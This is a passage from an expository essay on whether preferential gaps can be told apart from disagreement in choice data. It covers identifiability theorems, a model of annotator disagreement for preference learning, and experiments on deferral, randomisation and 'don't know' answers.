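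The rough reason is that when no matching exists, some group of types picks from fewer options than it has types. Their columns in *M* are then not independent, so the analyst can add members to some types and remove them from others without changing any option's total.

Kops and colleagues apply the theorem to incomplete preferences in an example with four options. Everyone has the same underlying ranking, *x* ≻ *y* ≻ *z* ≻ *w*, but people differ in how finely they discriminate. Type 1 can tell any two options apart, type 2 only options at least two places apart, type 3 only the best from the worst, and type 4 cannot tell any apart. Each person picks at random among the options she does not regard as worse than another.

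| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options she might pick | *x* | *x*, *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |

Only one matching is possible. Type 1 must take *x*, which leaves *y* for type 2, *z* for type 3 and *w* for type 4.

If each type picks evenly among its options, the pooled choice frequencies determine each type's share of the population. Suppose the frequencies are 62% for *x*, 22% for *y*, 12% for *z* and 4% for *w*. Only type 4 ever picks *w*, and it does so a quarter of the time, so type 4 makes up 16% of the population. Type 4 also contributes 4 of the 12 percentage points for *z*. The other 8 come from type 3, which picks *z* a third of the time and so makes up 24%. The same reasoning gives 20% for type 2 and 40% for type 1. On this account, 60% of the population cannot rank some of the options.

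Kops and colleagues describe the close options as "incomparable or indifferent", but by the sweetening test some of them are incomparable. Type 2 cannot rank *z* against *y*, and she cannot rank *x* against *y* either, even though she prefers *x* to *z*. This seems more like a failure to notice small differences than a conflict between values, though the mathematics doesn't depend on the cause.

The calculation relied on knowing that each type picks evenly. The theorem's proof shows that the columns of *M* are independent, but recovering the types' shares also requires knowing the probabilities in those columns. If those probabilities are unknown, the totals of 62%, 22%, 12% and 4% could come from a population made up entirely of type 4 that picks the options at those rates.

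The completion rule can also hide the gaps completely. In a variant of the example, people who cannot rank their options take whichever is most noticeable. If the best option always stands out most, everyone picks *x*, and the fully undecided are indistinguishable from people with a complete ranking. The types are identifiable if each option is sometimes more noticeable than all the better ones, which can happen at different times for different options. Type 2 then sometimes picks *y*, type 3 sometimes picks *z* and type 4 sometimes picks *w*, as the matching requires. Kops and colleagues say that the types are identifiable only if the options are sometimes noticeable in exactly the reverse order of their quality, but this condition is stronger than necessary.

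A second theorem removes the need to know the probabilities in advance by having each person choose on three occasions. It assumes that her type stays the same and that, given her type, the three choices are independent. The data are the shares of people who give each combination of three answers. Let *r* be the number of types, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be numbers, one for each occasion, such that any group of that many types has a matching with the options on that occasion. If

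*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2,

then both the types' shares and their choice probabilities are identifiable for almost all values, apart from the question of which label belongs to which type. In the four-option example each *v* is 4, and 12 is more than the required 10. But the analyst now needs to know which three answers came from the same person, and pooled data do not contain this information.

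### What happens when people may also disagree

The example depends on everyone sharing one underlying ranking, which rules out disagreement. Since everybody regards *w* as the worst option, anyone who picks it must be unable to compare it with the others. But the totals would be the same if 62% of people firmly liked *x* best, 22% *y*, 12% *z* and 4% *w*. The analyst would still conclude that 60% of the population has gaps in their preferences, when nobody does.

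Kops and colleagues' theorem can be applied in a few steps to a choice between two careers, A and B, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose there are three types of people. Firm A people always pick A, firm B people always pick B, and people with a gap pick A with some probability *g*.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking A | 1 | 0 | *g* |
| Probability of picking B | 0 | 1 | 1 − *g* |

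A matching would have to assign each of the three types a different option, and there are only two options, so by the theorem the types' shares are never identifiable. The table also shows why. The gap column is a weighted average of the other two, so we can swap any 100 people with gaps for 100*g* firm A people and 100(1 − *g*) firm B people without changing the totals. If the answers split evenly and *g* is 1/2, the share of people with gaps could be anything from 0% to 100%.

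A lopsided split narrows the range if the analyst knows *g*. Coin-flippers give half their answers to the less popular option, so their share of the population can be at most twice that option's share of the answers. If 95% of answers favour A, at most 10% of people are coin-flippers. If *g* is unknown, this limit disappears, because the whole population might be undecided and choose A 95% of the time out of habit.

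Including the questions about A+ leaves the problem as it was. Over the three comparisons A against B, A+ against B, and A+ against A, the first-named option wins with these probabilities:

- firm law: 1, 1, 1
- firm philosophy: 0, 0, 1
- gap, with coin flips: 1/2, 1/2, 1

The last row is still the average of the other two. A marginal person, who ranks philosophy between the two salaries, has the probabilities 0, 1, 1, which no mixture of the other rows can produce. The sweetening question therefore shows the share of marginal people in this population but gives no information about the share with gaps.

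Adding more options doesn't help either. If each option has some people who firmly prefer it to all the others, matching those types to options uses up every option and leaves none for a type with gaps. To identify gaps from pooled choices out of a single set, an analyst has to assume that some option is nobody's favourite, which is often hard to defend on contested questions.

With three types, the theorem about three occasions requires a total of at least 8, but forced choices between two options provide only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and someone who answers the same question differently on different occasions belongs to neither firm type. If two of the three questions also allowed a third answer that undecided people sometimes gave, the total would reach the required 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

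## What repeated questions and an abstention option add

A researcher who cannot tell indecision from disagreement in pooled forced choices can put the same question to the same person twice, or add a third answer such as "cannot compare". In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what each change adds. The paper was written for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and contains no data from real people, so its value lies in the proofs. Kops and colleagues wanted the share of every type in the population. Saravanan and colleagues want only three summary numbers for each question, and two answers per person are enough for the one that describes disagreement.

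### Three quantities for each question

In the model, a person who compares A with B has a *latent answer*, the one she would give if the form allowed everything. It is +1 if she prefers A, −1 if she prefers B, and 0 for anything else, including a tie, a refusal or incomparability. Her latent answer may change from one occasion to the next, but the chances of the three answers are stable features of the person. Two numbers describe them:

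- *a* is the chance that her latent answer is 0.
- *m* is the chance of +1 minus the chance of −1, or how far she leans towards A on average.

Someone who firmly prefers A has *a* = 0 and *m* = 1. Someone who can never compare the two options has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0. Someone whose preference shifts with mood has *a* = 0 and an *m* between −1 and 1.

Three quantities then describe the population:

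- The *mean direction* μ (mu) is the average of *m*.
- *Persistent disagreement* τ (tau) is the variance of *m* between people.
- The *non-binary share* α (alpha) is the average of *a*.

τ is not the variance of the recorded answers. If everyone leans towards A to the same degree, τ is 0, however much their answers vary from day to day. If half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B, τ is 1. Saravanan and colleagues add that a stable difference between people need not be a difference in values, because two annotators may simply read the instructions differently every time.

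When the form forces a choice, a person whose latent answer is 0 picks either option with equal probability, independently each time. On average, half of these picks favour A, so the expected share of pooled answers that favour A is (1 + μ)/2.

### What pooled answers leave open

That formula already shows that pooled forced choices determine μ. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, had likewise identified the overall choice probabilities as what such data encode. The new theorem concerns the other two quantities. For a given μ, the pooled answers are compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy

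α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others.

A person's lean in either direction can't exceed the chance that she has a preference, so |*m*| ≤ 1 − *a*. Averaging this over everyone gives the first limit, |μ| ≤ 1 − α. For the second, *m* lies between −1 and 1, so *m*² ≤ |*m*| ≤ 1 − *a*, and the average of *m*² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², so τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

To show that some population produces each permitted pair, Saravanan and colleagues construct two populations for any permitted μ and α. In one, everybody is alike, with *a* = α and *m* = μ, so τ is 0. In the other, a share α can never compare the options, a share (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefer A, and the remaining (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefer B, which puts τ at its upper limit. Mixing the two populations in different proportions does not change μ or α and produces every value of τ in between.

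Suppose 70% of pooled answers favour A, so that μ is 0.4. Then α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. Three populations show how different the people behind that 70% can be:

- In the *noisy* population, everyone always has a preference, but it fluctuates, and each person prefers A on 70% of occasions.
- In the *firm* population, 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B.
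- In the *mostly undecided* population, 40% always prefer A and 60% have a gap, and nobody prefers B. Half of the undecided people's coins land on A, which brings A's share up to 70%.

| Population | τ | α | Two different people disagree | Same person disagrees with herself | A / B / third answer, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 70 / 30 / 0 |
| Firm | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 70 / 30 / 0 |
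| Mostly undecided | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 40 / 0 / 60 |

A developer might want to average out the noise in the first population, build a system that adapts to each user for the second, and for the third ask further questions or have the system withhold recommendations. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no rule based on pooled forced choices can reliably pick the right action, however many of those choices are collected. If two populations produce the same answers but require different actions, the rule's error rates in the two add up to at least 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

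Disagreement between subgroups can also be hard to recover. An ICML position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot determine both how large each subgroup is and what its members prefer, no matter how large the sample is.

### Asking the same person twice

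Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The difference between these rates is τ/2, so doubling it gives τ. In the mostly undecided population, τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24.

In the model, only a person's stable lean connects her two answers. If she agrees with herself more often than two strangers agree with each other, the extra agreement must come from stable differences between people.

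Repeated questions put an upper limit on α but don't determine it. By the theorem, α is at most 1 − μ² − τ, which is twice the rate at which people contradict themselves. Nobody in the firm population does, so nobody there can have a gap. In the mostly undecided population the rate is 30%, so the non-binary share could be as high as 60%. It could also be zero, because the 60% who give inconsistent answers might have a definite preference each time, as likely to be for A as for B.

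Political scientists have argued about this ambiguity since the 1960s, because people surveyed more than once often change their answers. Philip Converse thought that many voters had no real opinion on the issues (a latent answer of 0, in the terms used here) and chose almost at random. Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories, which would mean that voters have a preference but report it with error. Hill and Kriesi (2001) extended Converse's model to allow for people who change their minds for good reasons, and concluded that even the unstable group did not answer essentially at random.

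The model treats each person's leanings as fixed, so a change of mind is also a problem for it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that data from two points in time cannot distinguish a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation. Someone who was persuaded between the two interviews would count as noisy.

### Adding a third answer

If the form has a button for "neither", and people press it whenever their latent answer is 0, the share who press it is α. The share who pick A minus the share who pick B is μ. The button separates the mostly undecided population from the other two, because 60% of its members press it and none pick B.

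With the button alone, an analyst can't tell the noisy population from the firm one, since both give 70% for A and 30% for B. In general, τ could still be anywhere between 0 and 1 − α − μ². Even the 40/0/60 result could mean either that the same 60% of people are always stuck, or that everyone is stuck 60% of the time and prefers A otherwise. The analyst therefore needs repeated questions as well as the button to find all three quantities.

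Researchers who let people choose neither option also have to keep those answers in the data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies and can call a tie. Its main analysis discards the ties. Among pairs of models that were nearly level on the remaining votes, the median share of ties was 21.1%, and counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the estimated margins at the lower end.

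Half-votes give the same average result as a fair coin, so the mostly undecided population still comes out at 70% for A. Discarding the third answers would leave only the people who prefer A, and the data would show unanimous support for A even though 60% of the population could not compare the two options.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis make a different proposal with a confusingly similar name in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025). They argue for "ternary preferences", meaning rankings of three or more replies. Such rankings help to identify which preferences different people have, but they don't add a way for people to report that they have no preference.

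### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough to choose the right action for every question. Suppose the developer sets a cut-off for τ and another for α, and let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its cut-off. With *Q* questions and an acceptable chance δ of making any mistake, it is enough to collect, for each question:

- (32/Γ²) × ln(6*Q*/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
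- (128/Γ²) × ln(6*Q*/δ) pooled forced choices, and
- (2/Γ²) × ln(6*Q*/δ) answers with the third option.

For a single question with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 15,300 repeated pairs, 61,300 pooled choices and 960 answers with the button. For a thousand questions, each question needs nearly 2.5 times as many.

These are guarantees for the worst case, and rough estimates need much less data. In the mostly undecided population, about 100 people with a button would give α with a standard error of 0.05. Estimating τ as precisely would take about 340 people who each answer twice, if the analyst already knows μ well. The button requires fewer people because it shows α directly, while the analyst has to calculate τ from two other estimates.

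Very small samples also bias the simplest estimate of τ, which is too low by (1 − μ²)/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of pooled answers. With ten answers and μ = 0.4, the average error is 0.084, over a third of the true value in the mostly undecided population. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected formula.

If each pair of replies receives only a few labels, a developer can't measure τ for each pair, but she can estimate its average. For each pair, she needs answers from two people and a second answer from one of them. Across many pairs, she can calculate how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Subtracting the second rate from the first and doubling the result estimates the average τ. She then knows how much of the disagreement in her data is stable, but not which pairs it comes from.

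All the tests of the theory are synthetic. In the main one, Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 questions in three equal groups, each of which called for a different action but had the same set of values for μ. Each question had 512 pooled choices, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and the same number of answers with a third option as repeated pairs. Only a rule that used both the repeated pairs and the answers with a third option reliably found all three actions. The rule for pooled choices always treated disagreement as noise, so it was bound to be right exactly a third of the time. Because the simulated people followed the model perfectly, including its fair coin, the test confirms the algebra and gives some idea of useful sample sizes, but it couldn't have exposed a false assumption about real people.

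### When people settle a gap by habit

The assumption most likely to fail is that people who cannot compare two options choose at random each time they are asked. Someone who cannot compare law with philosophy may always choose law because her parents were lawyers. Her answers will then match those of someone who firmly prefers law, however many times both are forced to choose between the two.

Let A be law and B philosophy in the mostly undecided population. Suppose half of the undecided people habitually pick law and the other half habitually pick philosophy. The pooled answers still favour law by 70% to 30%, and strangers still disagree 42% of the time. But everyone now gives the same answer each time they are asked, so the calculation from repeats gives τ = 0.84 and limits α to 0. An analyst would conclude that 70% of people firmly prefer law, 30% firmly prefer philosophy and nobody has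 a gap, when in fact 60% have a gap and nobody prefers philosophy.

When undecided people answer by habit, repeated questions make their gaps look like disagreement. If a share *h* of the undecided people follow a habit and the rest flip coins, the estimate of τ in this example is 0.24 + 0.6*h*. If half follow a habit, the estimate is 0.54, more than double the true value. A developer who relied on this estimate might build a personalised system that reinforces each user's habits without showing that the choice was open.

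Memory can have the same effect, because a person who first answered at random may remember her answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Waiting longer before asking again makes this less likely, but gives her more time to change her mind.

A habit that depends on the order of the options is easier to handle. Suppose undecided people always choose the option listed first. If the order stays the same when the question is repeated, they appear to have firm preferences. If the researcher reverses the order, they switch every time. In the example, people then contradict themselves 60% of the time, which is more often than strangers disagree, and the estimate of τ is negative, which is impossible for a variance. If she instead randomises the order each time she asks, undecided people's choices are equivalent to the fair coin flips that the model assumes. Randomising the order doesn't correct for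 a habit of choosing the more familiar career.

A better remedy is to repeat the question with the third answer available both times. This method, which Saravanan and colleagues cover in an appendix, requires no assumption about coins. In the example, 60% press the button twice and 40% pick law twice, which gives the correct τ of 0.24 whatever the undecided people would have done on a forced choice. Repeating the question also shows whether the same people press the button each time, which distinguishes a population in which 60% are always stuck from one in which everyone is stuck 60% of the time. Only the first fits a lasting preferential gap.

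A researcher who has separate data from forced repeats and from the button can at least check whether they are consistent. With habits, she would find τ = 0.84 and α = 0.6, but by the theorem τ can be at most 0.24 when α is 0.6 and μ is 0.4. So something in the model must be wrong, and habit is an obvious possible explanation.

The check can miss habits, though. Suppose 80% of people have preferences that fluctuate evenly between A and B, while the other 20% have gaps and settle them by habit, half always choosing A and half always choosing B. Forced repeats give τ = 0.2 and the button gives α = 0.2, well within the limit of 0.8. The check passes even though all the apparent persistent disagreement comes from people with gaps.

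Interpreting the button also means assuming that people press it exactly when they have no preference. A person with a habit might pick law without considering the third answer, and a person with a slight preference might press the button to save effort. Survey interviewers face the second problem when someone says "don't know", and some respond by probing for an answer. Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality*, warn that this can make the data worse by adding measurement error. But probing could be useful here. If a researcher records who first said "cannot compare" and then asks those people to choose anyway, on more than one occasion, she can see whether they choose at random or follow habits.

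### When the coin is unfair

Undecided people may not choose evenly, even if they choose afresh each time. Let λ be the chance that they pick A, and let *c* = 2λ − 1, which is 0 if they choose evenly, 1 if they always pick A and −1 if they always pick B. The share of pooled answers for A is (1 + μ + *c*α)/2. The answers no longer determine μ, even if the analyst knows *c*, because a stronger preference for A and a larger undecided group that favours A have the same effect on this share.

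If *c* is unknown, a 70% majority for A is compatible with any μ from −0.3 to 0.7. At the lower end, 30% of people firmly prefer B and the other 70% have a gap and always pick A, so A wins even though everyone with a preference prefers B. At the upper end, 70% firmly prefer A and the other 30% have a gap and always pick B. Saravanan and colleagues therefore present the fair coin as the most favourable case for forced choice, and their impossibility results hold even in that case.

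The theory doesn't predict how lopsided people's choices are when they are undecided, but language models' choices can be very lopsided in such cases. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions whose answer depends on how someone breaks a tie. Removing the option "uncertain" turned almost all of those answers into "yes".

### Ties and gaps need separate answers

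A latent answer of 0 may mean that a person values the options equally or that she cannot compare them. The quantity α includes both cases, and Saravanan and colleagues say it should not be read as a measure of incomparability. In another extension of the model, they split α into a share of ties and a share of incomparable pairs. With a single "neither" button, the analyst can determine only the sum of these shares. Determining each share takes separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare", and the analyst still needs repeated questions to find τ.

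An abstention option can't isolate the inability to compare if it also covers other judgments. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The last label applied when both replies were wrong or malformed, as well as when the annotator couldn't judge them reliably. An annotator may choose it because she is sure that both replies are equally useless, which is nearly the opposite of being unable to compare them.

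Researchers don't always separate indifference from incomparability in theory either. An appendix to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) rightly distinguishes ties from disagreement, and treats several annotators all choosing "tie" as shared indifference. But it then attributes ties to some options being roughly equivalent and others incomparable. If annotators use the tie button in both cases, a count of ties can't show how many of them couldn't compare the options.

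The sweetening test could help when a single "neither" button covers both indifference and inability to compare. On forced choices, the test failed to separate an undecided population from a divided one, but a third answer lets undecided people say so. Suppose 60% press "neither" for law against philosophy, and 35% still press it after a small rise in the lawyer's salary. Anyone who was exactly indifferent before should now choose law, so most of the remaining 35% probably can't compare the two careers. Some of the people who stopped pressing "neither" may also have been unable to compare them, if even a small rise was enough to settle the choice. The researcher doesn't need to know who gave which answer, but people must notice the higher salary and prefer it.

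## Experiments that look for gaps in single persons

Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated people, but economists have let real people decline to choose since the 1980s. In the earliest such experiments known to Nielsen and Rigotti (*Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, 2022), Cohen, Jaffray and Said asked subjects to choose between a gamble and a sure sum and accepted "I do not know" as an answer. About 10% of subjects gave that answer. But the experimenter then chose for them, and some may have liked having someone else decide. Later experiments have had a similar problem, because people who decline to choose usually get something in return, such as more time or a coin toss, and may want it for its own sake.

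### Paying to wait

Danan notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) that a person's choices reveal her preferences straightforwardly if her preferences are complete. To test whether people's preferences are complete, Danan and Ziegelmeyer let subjects in *Are preferences complete?* (2006) postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount to a later session, at a small cost. The cost works like the sweetening test. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, because she can take either option now and keep the money. Someone with a gap might pay.

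Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that their subjects were still risk averse once they allowed for this. The main objection is that people also pay to keep their options open. A subject with complete preferences may pay to delay a choice if she expects to know more next week about her finances or her mood. Pooled forced choices would have shown only what share of people took the lottery at each sure amount, not the gaps in their preferences or their wish to wait. An economist would normally attribute the split to different attitudes to risk.

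Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, used ordinary goods instead of gambles. They showed students at St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets, all drawn from the same set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that were hard to trade off. One was a wireless model from an obscure brand, for example, and another was a basic model from a famous brand. Half of the design was a standard forced choice, and in the other half subjects could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. Winners who had chosen and then changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

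According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of subjects used the option to defer. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices when they chose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that a model with gaps fitted most deferring subjects better than ordinary utility maximisation did. In that model, a person chooses if one option on the menu beats all the others and otherwise defers. Subjects who deferred also scored higher on indecisiveness in a personality questionnaire, and indecisive subjects who had to choose were more likely to contradict themselves.

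In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before the final choice, so paying to defer might have been a sensible way to get information. The second experiment removed that opportunity, but people might still have deferred to avoid a tiresome decision, and deferring cost very little. A subject paid only if the experimenters drew that menu and she also won, so the expected cost of one deferral was less than a penny in either experiment. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. Deferral combined with consistent choices elsewhere is better evidence, because someone who was merely bored would be less likely to show both.

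The pooled version of this experiment would record only how many times people chose each headset from each menu. A person contradicts herself when she chooses one headset over another on one menu and does the opposite on a larger menu. These contradictions would not show up in the totals, so most of the difference between the forced and unforced groups would disappear.

Experiments with costly deferral still count a person who picks one headset as preferring it. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which subjects could show indifference by selecting several options from the same menu. The choices of nearly 60% of the subjects closely fitted one of three models, which allow for ties, gaps or both. The other roughly 40% fitted none of them closely, and some people's answers may be too erratic to reflect any stable preference,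 with or without gaps.

### Choosing a coin toss

People often choose differently when offered the same choice between lotteries again (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025). Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested whether people do this on purpose. In their 2017 experiment, 70% of subjects varied their answers when the same question was repeated, and many would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. In a later experiment, each row of a list offered a choice between a fixed lottery and one that changed slightly from row to row. Subjects could choose either lottery or set the chance of getting each, in steps of 10 percentage points.

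The list works as a repeated sweetening test, so someone who still wants to randomise over many consecutive rows is not acting as if she were indifferent. Between 50% and 75% of subjects randomised in a way that fits a range of imprecise preference.

A person may also randomise over a range without having a gap. In expected utility theory, the utility of a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of theirs, so the toss can never be better than both. Other theories drop this assumption but keep completeness, so a person may prefer the coin toss to either lottery, much as someone may prefer a mixed portfolio to either of two single shares. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that Agranov and Ortoleva said their own data could not formally separate the two explanations.

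The problem gets worse if some of the odds are unknown. Suppose one bet has a 50% chance of winning a prize, and another has between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning the same prize. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a chance between 35% and 65%. A person who dislikes unknown odds may want the toss because it narrows the range, which is called *hedging*, even if she can rank everything on offer.

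Cettolin and Riedl (2019) studied choices of this kind in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. For each of a series of pairs, subjects could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a prospect with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. About half of them made choices inconsistent with any model that assumes both completeness and certainty independence (mixing both options with the same sure amount does not change their ranking), so at least one of those assumptions has to be given up. Cettolin and Riedl reject three other explanations: mistakes, distorted probabilities and indifference that is not transitive. They find that about half of the subjects fit a theory with gaps, derived from Truman Bewley's, in which a person ranks two prospects only if one is better under every probability she takes seriously. The pattern also held when the prizes were changed. According to Nielsen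 and Rigotti, Cettolin and Riedl attribute some of the randomising to gaps and the rest to people who like to randomise.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) deal with hedging more directly in *Difficult Decisions*. They work out which choices are possible under broad classes of complete preferences, including ones that favour hedging, and treat only choices outside that set as evidence of a gap. Many of the choices that violated expected utility theory also fell outside the set. The method misses any gap that happens to produce a choice within the set. Halevy and colleagues conclude that indifference, hedging and incompleteness all contribute to deliberate randomisation, so counting everyone who asks for a coin toss would overstate how common gaps are.

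Pooled forced choices would have erased the deliberate part entirely and left what looks like an ordinary difference in tastes.

### Asking people whether they know

In the most direct test, Nielsen and Rigotti showed 639 people recruited online pairs of gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also faced the same 50 comparisons as forced choices, with the order of the two parts randomised.

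They designed the payment to encourage subjects to say when they were unsure. For the unforced part, a program estimated a subject's tastes from her answers, ignoring any question she had answered with "I don't know". It then predicted which gamble she would prefer in a question she had never seen, and paid her according to that gamble. She therefore had a reason to state the preferences she was sure of and to answer "I don't know" when she was in doubt.

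Of the subjects, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once. They did so on 3.3 of 50 questions on average, and the most undecided person did so 17 times. Across all subjects, this answer made up 2.1% of comparisons with the first gamble above and 3.3% of comparisons with the second. Ties made up 4.5% of each. Ties and gaps together therefore made up about 7% of comparisons, and gaps were less than half of that.

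Subjects seem to have understood the difference between a tie and a gap. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones. In an extra treatment with 200 new people, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as needlessly complicated sums. About half of the subjects said they didn't know how to rank the complicated pairs, and 76% said so at least once.

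Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether the gaps fit the theory. If someone cannot rank a gamble against a reference gamble, she should not prefer the reference once the other gamble is improved. When subjects stated a strict preference after the improvement, 87% of those preferences favored the improved gamble. But the figure for reported ties was similar, at 89%. The check also leaves out subjects who still said "I don't know" after the improvement, which is the answer a sweetening test looks for. So the result is good evidence that people answered sensibly, but weaker evidence that they had gaps instead of ties.

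Doubt about the odds was not the main cause of the gaps. Of the subjects who were certain how likely the word of the day was to be a verb, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the experimenters replaced the word of the day with a card draw and announced the odds, 37% still reported a gap. People seem not to have known how much risk they were willing to take, and more facts about the gambles would not have told them.

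In the forced part, people had to choose and could not report these gaps. Forced choices were intransitive in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the unforced part, or 3.3% if we also count contradictions that involve ties. Some of the intransitivity came from questions that the same person had marked as ties or gaps, which appeared in 29% of the intransitive cases and 22% of the others.

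When forced to choose, subjects also went against their own stated strict preferences 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps that people are unaware of, in which case 98% of their subjects have incomplete preferences. The 98% figure deserves little weight, since a few mistakes are enough to produce it.

If someone with complete preferences has a 6% chance of slipping on each of 45 questions, they have a 94% chance of at least one reversal. Slips seem to have been common, because even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, 11% of answers failed to rank it higher.

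A better argument for hidden gaps is that reversals were more common on the questions where other people said "I don't know". The correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But people also make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value to them, and this could produce both the reversals and some of the "I don't know" answers.

If Nielsen and Rigotti had kept only pooled forced choices, their data would have shown almost no sign of the gaps that 252 people reported. Even if all 252 had resolved their gaps in the same direction, the average share choosing either gamble would have moved by only two or three percentage points. As Nielsen and Rigotti say, pooled forced choices are a fair guide to what most people prefer when the gambles are simple. They expect more gaps and more inconsistency when the options are complex.

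### What else hesitation could mean

Estimates of how many people hesitate depend heavily on how an experiment lets them express hesitation. In an experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, included in the table, subjects could mark rows of a price list as "not sure" but also had to say where they would switch from one option to the other.

| Experiment | How subjects could express hesitation | Share of subjects counted as hesitant |
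|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Jaffray and Said | Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | about 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Pay to defer | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say they don't know how they rank two gambles | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Leave the choice to a random device | about half |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, later experiment | Set the chance of each option | 50–75% |
| Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer | Mark rows as "not sure" | 87% |

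These figures measure different things. A price list changes one option in small steps, so it is likely to pass through any range where a person finds the comparison hard, whereas a fixed set of gambles may miss that range. Cubitt and colleagues' subjects could also mark a row as "not sure" without changing their pay, because only the switching point affected it.

A rival explanation is that a person might have a preference she could discover with effort, but decline to choose because the effort isn't worth it. If "I don't know" were only a way to skip a question, people should give it quickly. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took longest over it, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a strict preference, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance. This suggests that subjects weren't just skipping the question, but they could still have thought for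 ten seconds and given up before finding a preference.

Another possibility is that people are uncertain about their own tastes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that subjects who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment without any new information, as if they were learning what they liked. They cite Amartya Sen's distinction between *tentative* incompleteness, which comes from limited information and may go away, and *assertive* incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Both count as preferential gaps, but an assertive gap may remain even with more time and experience.

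Experiments may also miss some gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti think it reasonable that people develop rules of thumb for completing their preferences and report a gap only when those rules fail. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, similarly models people as trying to complete their incomplete preferences, and reports experimental support for the model. On this view, a confident answer can hide a gap, and the 39% figure is too low.

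### When differences between people look like difficulty

Researchers often cannot ask each person enough questions to study that person separately, so they pool everyone's answers and treat them as one typical person's. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how pooling can make a group whose members disagree look like people who find certain comparisons hard.

Si starts from a standard model called *simple scalability*. Each option has one utility, *u*, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

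P(*x*, *y*) = *F*(*u*(*x*), *u*(*y*)),

where *F* rises with the first utility and falls with the second. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. It follows that if people choose *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, they must choose *x* over *z* at least as often as in either of those comparisons, because *x* and *z* are further apart in utility.

Si reanalysed an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. Simple scalability then requires KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but it did so only 61% of the time. An analyst might conclude that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit. Si gives a population in which nobody finds anything hard:

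| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat ≻ M&M's ≻ Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks ≻ KitKat ≻ M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's ≻ KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat ≻ Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's | 3% |

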